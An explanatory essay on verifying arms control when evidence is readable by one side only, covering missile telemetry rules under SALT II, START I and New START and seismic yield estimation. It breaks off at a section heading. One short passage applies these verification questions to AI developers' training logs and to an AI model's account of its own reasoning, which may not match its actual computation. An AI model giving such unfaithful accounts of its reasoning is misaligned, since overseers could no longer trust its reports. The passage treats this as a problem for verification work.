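# How arms control verifies compliance when only one side can read the evidence

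## What a verifier needs, and how evidence comes to be readable by one side only

Arms control verification means judging whether a state keeps an agreement that limits its weapons. Such agreements cap the number of missiles a country may deploy, ban certain nuclear tests, or bar a country from building nuclear weapons. A government that accepts a limit wants to know that the other parties observe it too, but those parties hold much of the evidence. They build the missiles, run the test ranges and guard the storerooms, and they often understand their own measurements in a way no outsider can.

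The host is the party whose weapons, material or facilities are examined. The inspector is the party that checks the host's compliance. It can be a rival state or an agency such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Under a treaty between two nuclear powers, each side is both host and inspector.

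UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from a United Nations research institute and a London research centre, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply. Monitoring is the gathering part. A satellite photograph of forty missile silos is a product of monitoring, and the finding that forty silos are within the limit is verification. Good photographs are not enough for that finding, because both treaty texts and photographs leave room for argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, accordingly treats the evaluation of evidence as "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". The United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident, but not necessarily certain, of detecting a militarily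 significant violation early enough to respond.

Most of the evidence comes from national technical means, which are the verifying state's own satellites, radars and listening stations. It runs these from outside the host's territory and would run them for intelligence even without a treaty. In a data exchange, the host supplies figures, such as how many missiles it has and at which bases. On-site inspection uses people or sensors on the host's territory to check those figures.

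The two superpowers at first relied on national technical means alone to verify compliance. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the 1972 agreements on missile defences and missile launchers provided for no inspectors, and that inspections began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The Congressional Research Service counted over 1,700 notifications exchanged by the United States and Russia, and 33 inspections carried out between them, in the first eleven months of the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011. That treaty has since expired, and as of April 2026 nothing had replaced it.

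### Five kinds of one-sided evidence

Any of these channels can leave an inspector with evidence it cannot use, or with none. It happens in five ways.

1. The host withholds the data or encrypts them. A missile on a test flight radios measurements back to its makers, and the makers can scramble the signal.
2. The data reach the inspector, who cannot interpret them without something the host knows. Seismometers abroad pick up an underground nuclear explosion, but the strength of the shock depends on the rock at the test site as well as on the size of the bomb.
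3. The data come from instruments that the host could tamper with. The IAEA relies on cameras and seals in nuclear plants that the host's own staff run every day.
4. The data are too secret for the inspector to see. A detailed radiation measurement could prove that an object is a warhead and would also give away how it is built.
5. An accuser holds the data and will not show them. A government announces that another has broken a treaty and keeps back the intercepted message that convinced it.

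These problems need different solutions. Unscrambling would not help the seismologist, who already has the whole signal but lacks the geological data needed to interpret it. *Verification* (Krass 1985), a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), pointed out that two 1970s treaties on underground explosions provided for an exchange of geological and seismic data, but that these provisions were untested because the United States had not ratified the treaties.

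### Why a host that complies still hides things

A host that refuses inspection may be cheating, but a host with no forbidden weapons may also have good reason to refuse. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that access that shows whether a host is arming also shows where its bases are weak, how good its permitted weapons are, or who guards the president.

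They build the argument on a model of two states that bargain over a dispute in round after round. The host can secretly invest in arms at a cost k, and each investment has a chance λ of success. A success shows itself, because a newly armed host wants its rival to know. If the investment fails, the inspector still detects it with probability τ. An agreement that the host would keep, without any inspectors on its soil, is possible when

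δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the surplus that the agreement creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or fighting, G is what the host would gain from being armed compared with being caught and punished, and δ discounts future payoffs. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is what the host would lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected. The lowest τ that satisfies the inequality is Coe and Vaynman's "transparency requirement". If national technical means meet this requirement on their own, the parties do not need inspectors.

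Where they do not, the host has to open up. That raises τ, but it may also improve the inspector's prospects in a war or an arms race, so openness now has a ceiling as well as a floor. Above the ceiling, the inspector would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by honouring the deal, and a host that foresees this will refuse. Formally, what the inspector could get by attacking an opened host, plus what the host could get by shutting its doors and arming, must not exceed the total to be divided. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling.

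In the model, the leakage of other secrets is what prevents agreements. If openness gave away nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the host could accept more inspection.

How much sensitive information inspections reveal depends on what is limited and where the host keeps it. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium for a bomb) with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapon work is quick and small in scale, resembles conventional explosives testing, and could take place at any of many military bases, so a ban on it would send inspectors to far more sensitive places.

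Careful design can also reduce how much sensitive information an inspection reveals. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them at home. One obstacle was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the similar SS-25, which it would permit. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* describes the solution, a radiation sensor at the factory exit. The two missiles had the same first stage but different second stages, and the sensor could distinguish them inside a closed canister without showing American inspectors the rest of the SS-25.

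Iraq is the most striking historical case. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstructed visits involved places that mattered to Saddam Hussein's survival, such as his palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. He had reason to worry, because the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a study by Gregory Koblentz, cite captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the refusals as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

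The suspicion of Iraq did have a basis. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it meant to start again once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, which no recording can settle. But the recordings do support the more modest conclusion that a refusal is poor evidence of guilt if an innocent host would also have refused.

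Sometimes a state is hiding only its own weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty objected to inspection because it might reveal how far stocks of war material had run down. Britain could tolerate the shortage only as long as other countries did not know of it.

Some disputes over inspection are insincere, though. In *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his 1985 SIPRI book, Krass quotes Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the strategic arms talks that ended in 1972. President Nixon had told Smith to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet side proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles, and Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was unlikely to accept. Coe and Vaynman grant that Washington sometimes made such proposals in bad faith, but they argue that hawks could block treaties only because the inspections that would have satisfied them were unsafe to allow. That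 is a fair reply about hawks who doubt that anyone can check a treaty, but it does not address those who do not want the treaty. In a later book, published in 2026, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics, where a change of leader or social unrest can create the uncertainty that brings rivals to an agreement.

Inspectors also have secrets to protect. A state that publishes its proof of another's cheating may lose the source it would have used to detect the next violation, or may weaken other states' reasons to comply. Coe and Vaynman connect their trade-off with this "disclosure dilemma", which Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson described earlier.

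### Inspection as espionage

Soviet officials had made much the same point decades earlier and more bluntly. When the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946, its plan required a working control system before the United States gave up its weapons. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed a ban first, with methods of control to follow. Nikita Khrushchev explained the reasoning to John McCloy, President Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, on 27 July 1961. In the Soviet record, *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he argues that monitoring ahead of disarmament "would be nothing other than intelligence". He feared that the Americans would see what the Soviet Union had and might then drop disarmament altogether. He wanted monitoring to expand with each stage of disarmament, without covering anything reserved for the next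 stage.

According to SIPRI's chapter, McCloy insisted later that year that inspectors must also confirm that the forces each side kept did not exceed the agreed levels. The Soviet negotiator, Valerian Zorin, replied that his government favoured strict control over disarmament but rejected control over armaments. Both men had a point. An inspector who watches the host destroy a hundred missiles doesn't learn how many remain, and the limit applies to the remaining missiles. But a count of those missiles that includes their locations also gives the other side a list of targets.

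President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of 1955 shows that the same information can reassure a country or help it plan an attack. Each country would have let the other's reconnaissance aircraft fly freely over its territory, to calm fears of a surprise attack. Krass writes that the United States already had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces at that time, but chiefly lacked accurate information on where to aim them. The flights would have supplied that information. American officials could be just as protective of their own sites. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

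### Secret messages and genuine messages

A host may hide data, but even a perfectly secret message can be false, because encryption and data authentication are separate protections. Encryption transforms a message with a secret key so that only someone with the right key can read it. Data authentication proves that a message came from a given sensor and that nobody altered it on the way.

Suppose a treaty permits underground explosions of up to 150 kilotons, and an inspector's sensor on the host's territory has to report a reading of 160. To keep the number secret, the sensor adds a random key, 583, digit by digit without carrying: 1 + 5 is 6, 6 + 8 is 14, of which it keeps the 4, and 0 + 3 is 3, so it transmits 643. An eavesdropper who knows neither the key nor the size of the explosion learns nothing from that. But the host set off the explosion and knows the true figure, so it lowers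 the middle digit by two and passes on 623. The inspector subtracts 583 in the same way and reads 140, which is below the limit.

The sensor can send 160 in plain digits, followed by a four-digit tag that it computes from the message and a secret key. Anyone can read the number, but a host that changes 160 to 140 must also supply the tag for 140. Without the key it can only guess, with one chance in 10,000 of being right. (Real tags are much longer.) Plain text also lets the host see that the sensor is sending nothing else out of the country. The tag proves only that the sensor sent 160, so a host that has fooled the sensor itself will get a valid tag on a false reading.

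### The verifier's questions

An inspector faces a series of questions, best taken in order because there is little use in testing whether a record is genuine if nobody can say what it records. Does the host produce the data, and does the inspector receive them? Can the inspector read them and convert them into the quantity that the treaty limits? Are they genuine? Are they complete, or has the host handed over true records of ninety missiles and none of the other ten? If the host cannot let anyone see a measurement, can the inspector check it without seeing it? And when doubt remains, as it nearly always does, how strong must the evidence be before the inspector raises a complaint, builds up its own forces or leaves the treaty?

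The same questions apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's training logs, which the developer records on its own machines and in its own formats, and which contain commercial secrets. They also apply to an AI model's written account of its own reasoning, because the account comes from the system under inspection, and a reader can understand all of it without knowing whether it matches the computation that took place.

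## Keeping missile test data readable: telemetry rules from SALT II to New START

When a country tests a long-range missile, onboard sensors measure how hard the engines push, how fast they burn fuel, how the missile accelerates and when its parts separate. The missile radios these measurements, called telemetry, to the ground during the flight because most of the hardware will burn up or sink. The testing country's stations record the telemetry, and another country's ships, satellites or listening posts can too if the signal reaches them.

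According to the Congressional Research Service, a foreign listener can learn details from telemetry such as the missile's launch weight and throw-weight, how long the fuel burned, and how many times the missile manoeuvred to release reentry vehicles, the bodies that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

The host has a strong reason to broadcast true readings, because its engineers use the telemetry to find out why a missile fell short of its target, and false figures would mislead them. An eavesdropper therefore has some reason to trust measurements from the other side's instruments. But the host could also broadcast false readings and keep the true ones on a recorder recovered after the flight. *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985), a Washington Times article about a secret American report, quotes a related worry from Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence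 specialist at the Hoover Institution. He said the Soviet Union was bound to learn something about how the Americans listened, and the Americans had no way to check whether the Soviets were using the channel to pass information to them.

### Working out throw-weight from a radio signal

A missile with more throw-weight can carry more or heavier warheads. SALT II, the 1979 American-Soviet treaty named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, defined throw-weight as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys. An eavesdropper can calculate it from the rule that force equals mass times acceleration.

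Take an invented missile. Just before its last main stage burns out, the engine pushes with a force of 60 kilonewtons and the accelerometer reads 20 m/s². (An accelerometer in flight registers the push of the engine and leaves out gravity.) So

mass at burnout = 60,000 N ÷ 20 m/s² = 3,000 kg

That figure includes the spent stage. If the empty stage weighs 1,000 kg, then

throw-weight = 3,000 kg − 1,000 kg = 2,000 kg

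The thrust may also have to come from the telemetry. Suppose the fuel-flow readings show the engine burning 20 kg a second, so the missile loses 1,200 kg in the last minute. Over that minute, the thrust stays constant and the acceleration rises from 14.3 to 20 m/s², so the missile must have been 1.4 times as heavy at the start as at the end. The 1,200 kg it lost is therefore 0.4 times its final mass, which must be 3,000 kg. An eavesdropper who had the acceleration but not the fuel flow would know only the ratio of the two masses. A host can therefore prevent the calculation by scrambling just one channel.

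Percentage errors also grow during the calculation. If the eavesdropper's figure for the total mass is 5% too high, it is off by 150 kg. Subtracting the 1,000 kg empty stage leaves a throw-weight of 2,000 kg, but the error is still 150 kg, which is now 7.5%. A 100 kg mistake about the empty stage would add another 5%.

SALT II allowed each side to flight-test only one new type of light intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Under the treaty text, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an ICBM was new if it differed from those tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. A lighter load did not count as a difference if it came only from carrying fewer reentry vehicles or decoys, so the side checking compliance also had to know what the missile carried.

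Another clause required the reentry vehicle on certain single-warhead missiles of existing types to weigh at least half the throw-weight. This made it harder to test a missile with one light warhead while leaving room for others. On the invented missile, a reentry vehicle of 1,000 kg would just comply. An inspector who overestimated the throw-weight by 7.5% would put it at 2,150 kg, calculate a share of 46.5% and wrongly find a violation.

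### SALT II and the dispute over the SS-25

The 1972 agreements limited the number of launchers, which satellites can photograph. SALT II needed a rule about telemetry because satellites cannot photograph throw-weight. Article XV let each side encrypt its test data but banned deliberate denial of telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

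SALT II did not say which measurements verification required. As the Congressional Research Service points out, that left the country conducting the test to decide what to encrypt. Even a country that meant to comply could hardly know which data to leave unencrypted, because whether encrypting a channel impedes verification depends on what else the inspector can measure, which the inspector keeps secret.

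Both sides had helped to make the rule vague. In *SALT Shakers*, Miller (1985), a defence scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that both wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and that a more specific limit would have required the United States to disclose what its intelligence services could do. One of the American negotiators gives a more critical account in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He recalls that his side first demanded "No encryption, period", but in December 1978 accepted what he called a "Catch 22", in which the Soviet side promised not to encrypt anything the treaty's provisions covered, then refused to let the provisions cover what the Americans wanted. He opposed the treaty as a whole and had no reason to be generous, but his account is consistent with the final text, which limits throw-weight without listing the telemetry needed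 to check those limits.

Late in 1982 Moscow announced that it was testing the one new ICBM the treaty allowed, a missile with several warheads that the Americans called the SS-24. Some months later American intelligence detected tests of a single-warhead missile, the SS-25. A second new type would have broken the treaty, but the Soviet Union said the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The Reagan administration insisted that the SS-25 and SS-13 differed by more than 5%, but Miller notes that nobody said publicly by how much.

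The comparison was difficult because the characteristics of both missiles were uncertain. The Soviet Union had deployed few SS-13s, and American intelligence knew less about them than about newer and more important missiles. Moscow argued that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and so exaggerated the change. Humphrey (1980), a Republican senator who opposed SALT II, had anticipated this problem in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, where he asked how anyone could verify a change of 5% from a baseline known only to within 10%. Suppose analysts put an old missile's throw-weight at 2,000 kg, give or take 10%, and measure its successor at exactly 2,200 kg. The increase could be anywhere from zero, if the old missile could throw 2,200 kg, to 22%, if it could throw only 1,800 kg.

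Humphrey's objection holds for throw-weight, where the 5% limit applied, but his own example was weaker. He compared the 10% uncertainty with a 5% limit on growth in a missile's volume. The treaty limited length and diameter separately, not volume, and a missile that grew by 5% in both would have nearly 16% more volume.

Good telemetry from the SS-25 would have settled half of the comparison, but the Soviet Union encrypted much of it. According to Miller, Soviet encryption had been increasing since 1981. The secret 1984 American report that Gertz describes criticized encryption on tests of the SS-24, the SS-25 and the submarine-launched SS-N-20, and found no normally available substitute for the missing data from any of the three.

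American diplomats raised the SS-25 in the commission the two countries had set up for such questions. The Soviet commissioner denied concealing data. He added that neither side had "strict obligations to act in accordance" with SALT II, because the United States had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Then he asked the Americans to specify which information they could not pick up.

The Soviet Union's question about which encryption impeded verification was fair under the wording of Article XV. The treaty banned only encryption that did so, and the Soviet Union could not correct a problem that the United States would not identify. The United States refused to answer. Naming the channels it could not read would have revealed the limits of its receivers and allowed the Soviet Union to work out what the Americans could still collect.

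Miller thought the disagreement over encryption could still be resolved, since the Soviet Union could encrypt less on its next test, whereas it could not undo its tests of the SS-25. The two governments did not resolve it under SALT II.

### START I: everything in the clear

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, which the two presidents signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, required the testing side to make measurements on board during every flight test of an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) and to broadcast all of them. This duty no longer depended on what the inspector needed. With a few exceptions, the treaty banned encryption, jamming and narrow radio beams aimed away from foreign listeners. It also banned "encapsulation", which means storing data in a capsule or reentry vehicle for later recovery instead of broadcasting them.

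*Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (Semenov, 2021), a study for the PIR Center in Moscow, gives two reasons why START I depended on telemetry more heavily than SALT II had. The treaty capped the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tons, and it counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had tested it with. Flight tests supplied the evidence for both throw-weight and warhead numbers.

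START I's general ban also made it easier to complain. The accusing side only had to show that a signal was scrambled and that no exception applied, whereas under SALT II it had to argue that particular missing data mattered, which revealed which data it lacked.

The exceptions were narrow. They appear in the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002), the telemetry protocol with its later amendments:

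- The host could encrypt telemetry on tests of former and retired missile types, and on up to two tests a year of one existing type. Having chosen that type, it could not switch to another until the chosen one retired.
- Even on those tests it could encrypt only data about the front section, the part that carries the reentry vehicles, and only after the front section had separated from the rest. It could never encrypt data about the working of the stages or of the mechanism that releases the warheads.
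- It could encapsulate reentry-vehicle measurements from the plasma phase, when friction with the air surrounds the vehicle with charged particles that block radio. The American Minuteman II could encapsulate such data throughout its flight, because its designers had built it that way and changing it would have been expensive.

The second exception protected details of the warheads but left the inspector everything needed to determine throw-weight and count releases. As a safeguard on the plasma exception, the host had to broadcast, where possible, readings from the same vehicle before and after the plasma phase, and then some of the readings it had recorded during that phase. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an online copy of the official American commentary, explains that the broadcasts helped the other side verify that the tapes were authentic.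 The inspector could compare the tapes with what its own antennas had received.

The commentary also shows that a host had to broadcast whatever it measured but did not have to take any particular measurement. In principle, it could have left out a sensor that would have helped the inspector. But it would then have lost the reading too, and the treaty still required it to report the missile's acceleration, using engineering estimates if it had nothing better.

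#### Tapes and machines

Interception alone would have left gaps wherever the signal was weak or the listener was on the wrong side of the earth, so the host had to hand over recordings of all the telemetry from each test. The deadline was originally 50 days after the flight, and the parties later extended it to 65. The host could send copies, and if several ground stations had recorded the same signal, it could merge their recordings provided nothing was lost. Each tape came with a summary giving the missile type, the date, the tracks, the radio frequencies and the recording format. The summary also had to identify any parts of the flight that were recorded poorly or not at all, and explain why where possible.

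The two countries recorded on different machines, so each needed the other's equipment to play its tapes. Each had to demonstrate its tapes and players within 120 days of signing the treaty and let the other acquire the equipment. The U.S. Department of State's *Provision and Installation of Equipment*, an annex to the protocol, lists what they supplied. The Russian equipment included several magnetic recorders and a unit for demodulating the signal. The American equipment included an analogue tape recorder, a time-code reader, a Panasonic video cassette recorder and an RCA colour monitor. A team of up to 17 people could fly in to install the machines and confirm that they worked. The manuals could stay in the supplier's language.

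If the recipient found a tape incomplete or too poor to process, it notified the host, which had 45 days (originally 30) to send a better copy or explain why it could not. Such a complaint revealed nothing about the recipient's listening posts, because it concerned the host's own tape. But a recipient that accused the host of leaving out a signal would have had to admit to receiving that signal. Some disputes continued under the new rules. Semenov lists telemetry among the subjects on which the United States questioned Russian compliance while START I was in force.

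#### What turns the bits into measurements

A clean, unencrypted recording may still make no sense. Digital telemetry arrives as one long row of ones and zeros, and the host's engineers know how to divide it up because they designed the layout. START I required the host to share this knowledge, which the treaty called interpretive data.

A missile might send its telemetry in 10-bit words, with 100 words to a frame and 50 frames a second. Each frame would hold 1,000 bits, so the missile would send 50,000 bits a second. An inspector who recorded every bit without error would still face several problems in turn.

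A country intercepting the telemetry must find where each frame begins, which the missile marks with a fixed pattern called a synchronisation word. If each frame is 1,000 bits long, an analyst could notice the pattern recurring at that interval. The analyst must also work out how many bits make up each data word, since the frame could hold 100 ten-bit words or 125 eight-bit words. The wrong choice would split nearly every number in the wrong place.

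Suppose the analyst correctly locates word 37, which contains the bits 0110010000. If the most significant bit comes first, the value is 256 + 128 + 16 = 400. If the host's equipment sends the least significant bit first, the same bits represent 38. Starting one bit late would change the 400 to 800 if the next word begins with a zero.

An analyst who has the correct number, 400, still can't tell whether it is a pressure, a temperature or an acceleration. The host knows that word 37 is the acceleration along the missile's length and that each step represents 0.05 m/s², so the reading is 400 × 0.05 = 20 m/s². Word 37 may also hold the acceleration only in odd frames and a tank temperature in even ones. An analyst who doesn't know this sees a value that jumps back and forth 50 times a second.

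None of this is encryption, and an analyst with enough recordings can guess much of the layout, for instance by looking for a word whose value climbs steadily and drops when an engine cuts out. But this takes time, and the results may be wrong. Humphrey, relying on press reports, wrote that the Soviet Union first tested its SS-19 missile early in 1973, and that American intelligence took until early 1975 to produce estimates of the missile's size and throw-weight that it trusted enough to raise with Moscow. He placed those tests before the period of large-scale encryption.

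START I listed the interpretive data the host had to provide so that the other side could read the telemetry without guessing at its format. The host had to state the number of bits per word, words per frame and frames per second, the position of the synchronisation word, the place of each data element, and any words shared between elements. It also had to give the order of the bits, how negative numbers were written, and any compression or error correction. These requirements covered everything the missile broadcast except signals from the reentry vehicles.

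The host had to give names and conversion factors only for the data needed to determine the acceleration of the stages and the release mechanism, the times they separated, and the times of the commands and releases for reentry vehicles. All other elements needed only a label to tell them apart, so an inspector could read the number in telemetry word 52 without learning that it was, say, the temperature of a guidance computer.

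The host also had to supply a finished acceleration profile for the whole powered flight, with at least five values a second and a precision better than 0.1 m/s². For the invented missile, an error of 0.1 m/s² in an acceleration of 20 m/s² is 0.5%, which shifts the calculated mass by about 15 kg and the throw-weight by about 0.75%. This result is ten times more accurate than the estimate with the 5% error, provided that the thrust and the stage's empty weight are equally well known.

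These rules were a large change for the country conducting a test. According to the American commentary, both governments announced that, starting 120 days after signing START I, they would voluntarily stop encrypting and jamming telemetry from their missile tests. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1994.

### New START: a few launches a year

START I expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, kept only part of the telemetry exchange. New START's telemetry annex, as published by the U.S. Department of Defense, copies much of START I's technical list almost word for word. It differs in how many tests it covers and how much can be learned from a recording.

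| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Launches in the exchange | Every ICBM and SLBM flight test | An equal number from each side, at most five a year |
| Encryption | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Banned on launches the host may offer for exchange, allowed on the rest |
| Readings from reentry vehicles | On the tapes | Left out |
| Format and encoding | Described for each test | Described for each launch in the exchange |
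| Names and conversion factors | Required for acceleration, separation and releases | Not on the annex's list |
| Acceleration profile | Required | Not required |
| Delivery | Within 65 days of the test | Both sides at once, within 60 days of a joint decision |

Before a launch whose telemetry it might offer for exchange, the host had to announce the method of modulation (how the signal carries its data) and the radio frequencies, to the nearest tenth of a megahertz. For any other launch, it could use "any method of denying access" to the telemetry. The host chose which launches to share, so it could share a routine test of an old missile and encrypt the first flight of a new one.

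To keep the data readable, the annex required the host to send a complete set of interpretive data for every covered launch, rather than refer to an earlier one. If the host changed its recording format in a way that existing players could handle, it had to describe the change and supply a sample recording so the other side could check that the description was sufficient. It also had to sell playback equipment and spare parts on request, and train up to 14 of the other side's people to use and maintain the machines. If the same component failed twice, the host had to explain the likely cause.

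Yet under the annex, a recording was usable if the recipient could restore the data to the form they had on board before broadcast. For the invented missile, an inspector could then establish that word 37 has the value 400. The annex does not list the further information that this word records acceleration in steps of 0.05 m/s².

#### Why the two sides settled for less

Russia's main argument was that the data would serve no purpose under the new treaty. Semenov, who worked from leaked American cables about the talks, reports that American negotiators defended telemetry as evidence of a missile's throw-weight and of how many reentry vehicles it could carry. The Russians replied that neither side's draft limited throw-weight. New START would also count the warheads actually on the missiles, so nobody needed to know how many a missile could carry.

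The American government largely agreed on this point. When the treaty was announced, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates said that the United States did not need Russian telemetry to verify it. Some American supporters of arms control had argued similarly during the talks. In a blog post, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, argued that verification should follow from the limits the parties agree on, and that a treaty without a throw-weight limit could work with simpler telemetry rules.

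Russia also thought a full exchange of telemetry would be unequal, because it was developing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones. By Semenov's count, when the treaty was signed the Americans conducted no more than five tests a year and the Russians about ten. An equal exchange with a ceiling of five therefore left out at least half of the Russian tests.

Russia's other concern was missile defence. While START I was being negotiated, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty stopped both countries from expanding their defences. The United States had since left that treaty, and Russian officials suspected it of using START I telemetry to improve its interceptors. Semenov reports this suspicion without evidence, but data on how a missile's stages accelerate would plausibly help predict its path. He writes that New START's exchange left out such data, which in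 his view made the rest useless to American missile defence.

The Russians also complained that the United States had got around START I by developing its Trident II missile jointly with Britain. But Semenov considers this a minor issue, because Britain tested the missile only twice between 2011 and 2017.

The United States wanted telemetry in New START mostly for confidence and Senate votes. The Congressional Research Service notes that American intelligence had found the START I exchange useful, and that most analysts believed it had reduced worst-case guesses about the other side's missiles. According to press reports at the time, newer, mostly classified technology could supply the same information without Russian help. After senators visited the negotiations, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, was told to do her best to get telemetry into the treaty. Semenov concludes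 that winning Senate support was the real reason for the American demand, and that Russia gave way only in return for treaty language linking offensive weapons to missile defence.

The narrower exchange was defensible under New START, which limited deployed warheads and launchers, because inspectors could count warheads on the missiles themselves. But it could not have supported limits like those in SALT II or START I. If a future treaty again restricts throw-weight, or counts warheads by what a missile has carried in tests, inspectors will need readable data from every relevant test, including tests whose data the host would rather not share.

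### Suspension and expiry

New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The Kremlin promised to keep observing the limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. But Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also halted the data exchanges the treaty required, which had provided evidence of its compliance.

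After that, the United States had to rely mainly on its own national technical means to judge whether Russia was keeping its promise. New START did not require Russia to leave telemetry unencrypted on launches whose data it did not intend to share, so the telemetry rule lost most of its effect when the exchange ended.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer and called for a new agreement that would include China, but China refused to take part. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. He objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal.

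A day after New START expired, the Kremlin announced that Russian and U.S. negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had agreed that new arms talks should start soon. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed a report of an informal six-month extension and insisted that any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In August, the Moscow newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

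*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Agreeing on this aim does not restore New START's limits or its telemetry exchange. These lapsed with the treaty, as did its ban on concealing missiles at test ranges, which START I had also contained.

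## Calibrating a signal that both sides receive: seismic records and underground tests

A country can encrypt the radio signals from a missile test, but nobody can encrypt an underground nuclear explosion. The shock travels through the earth to anyone with a good seismometer. In July 1985, instruments in Norway recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times stronger than the background noise. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, reproduces the trace. (One kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons.)

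The inspector does not know how well the rock under the host's test site transmits seismic waves. The host can work this out because it knows the yields of its own tests and can compare them with the waves they produced.

### From ground motion to kilotons

Seismologists usually start with the P wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the body of the earth much as sound travels through air, and arrives first. On each station's record they measure the largest swing of the ground, A, in nanometres, and the duration of one cycle, T, in seconds. The body-wave magnitude is

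m = log(A/T) + B

where the logarithm is to base 10 and B corrects for distance. Suppose the ground swings by 400 nanometres, one cycle lasts a second, and B is 3.5. The logarithm of 400 is 2.6, so the magnitude is 6.1. Analysts average the results from many stations, because the rock under any one of them can strengthen or weaken the wave.

To convert magnitude into yield, they need explosions whose yields they already know. The magnitudes of these explosions fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the yield Y:

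m = a + b log Y

The constant b is the rate at which magnitude rises with yield, and a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion. The United States kept its official values of these constants for P waves secret. But Evernden and Marsh (1987), a government geophysicist and a defence analyst, pointed out that the United States had published the yields of enough of its tests for anyone to work out the relationship between magnitude and yield at the Nevada test site.

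The Office of Technology Assessment printed a formula for another type of wave, called Lg, which travels through the earth's crust. For explosions in water-saturated rock like that in Nevada, it is

m(Lg) = 3.943 + 1.124 log Y − 0.0829 (log Y)²

This gives a magnitude of 6.00 for 150 kilotons and 6.22 for 300 kilotons. Doubling the yield adds only about 0.2 to the magnitude, so an analyst who reads the magnitude of a 150-kiloton test 0.1 too high will overestimate its yield by more than a third.

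Between 75 and 300 kilotons this curve is almost straight, with a slope of about 0.76, so setting b to 0.75 is accurate enough to show how much the estimated yield depends on a. Suppose a Soviet test has a P-wave magnitude of 6.1, and consider two illustrative values of a. If a is 4.05, then log Y = (6.1 − 4.05) ÷ 0.75 = 2.73, and the yield is about 540 kilotons. If a is 4.45, log Y is 2.20 and the yield is about 160 kilotons. Under a limit of 150 kilotons, the first yield would be a flagrant violation, while the second would exceed the limit by less than the measurement error.

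### Hot rock and cold rock

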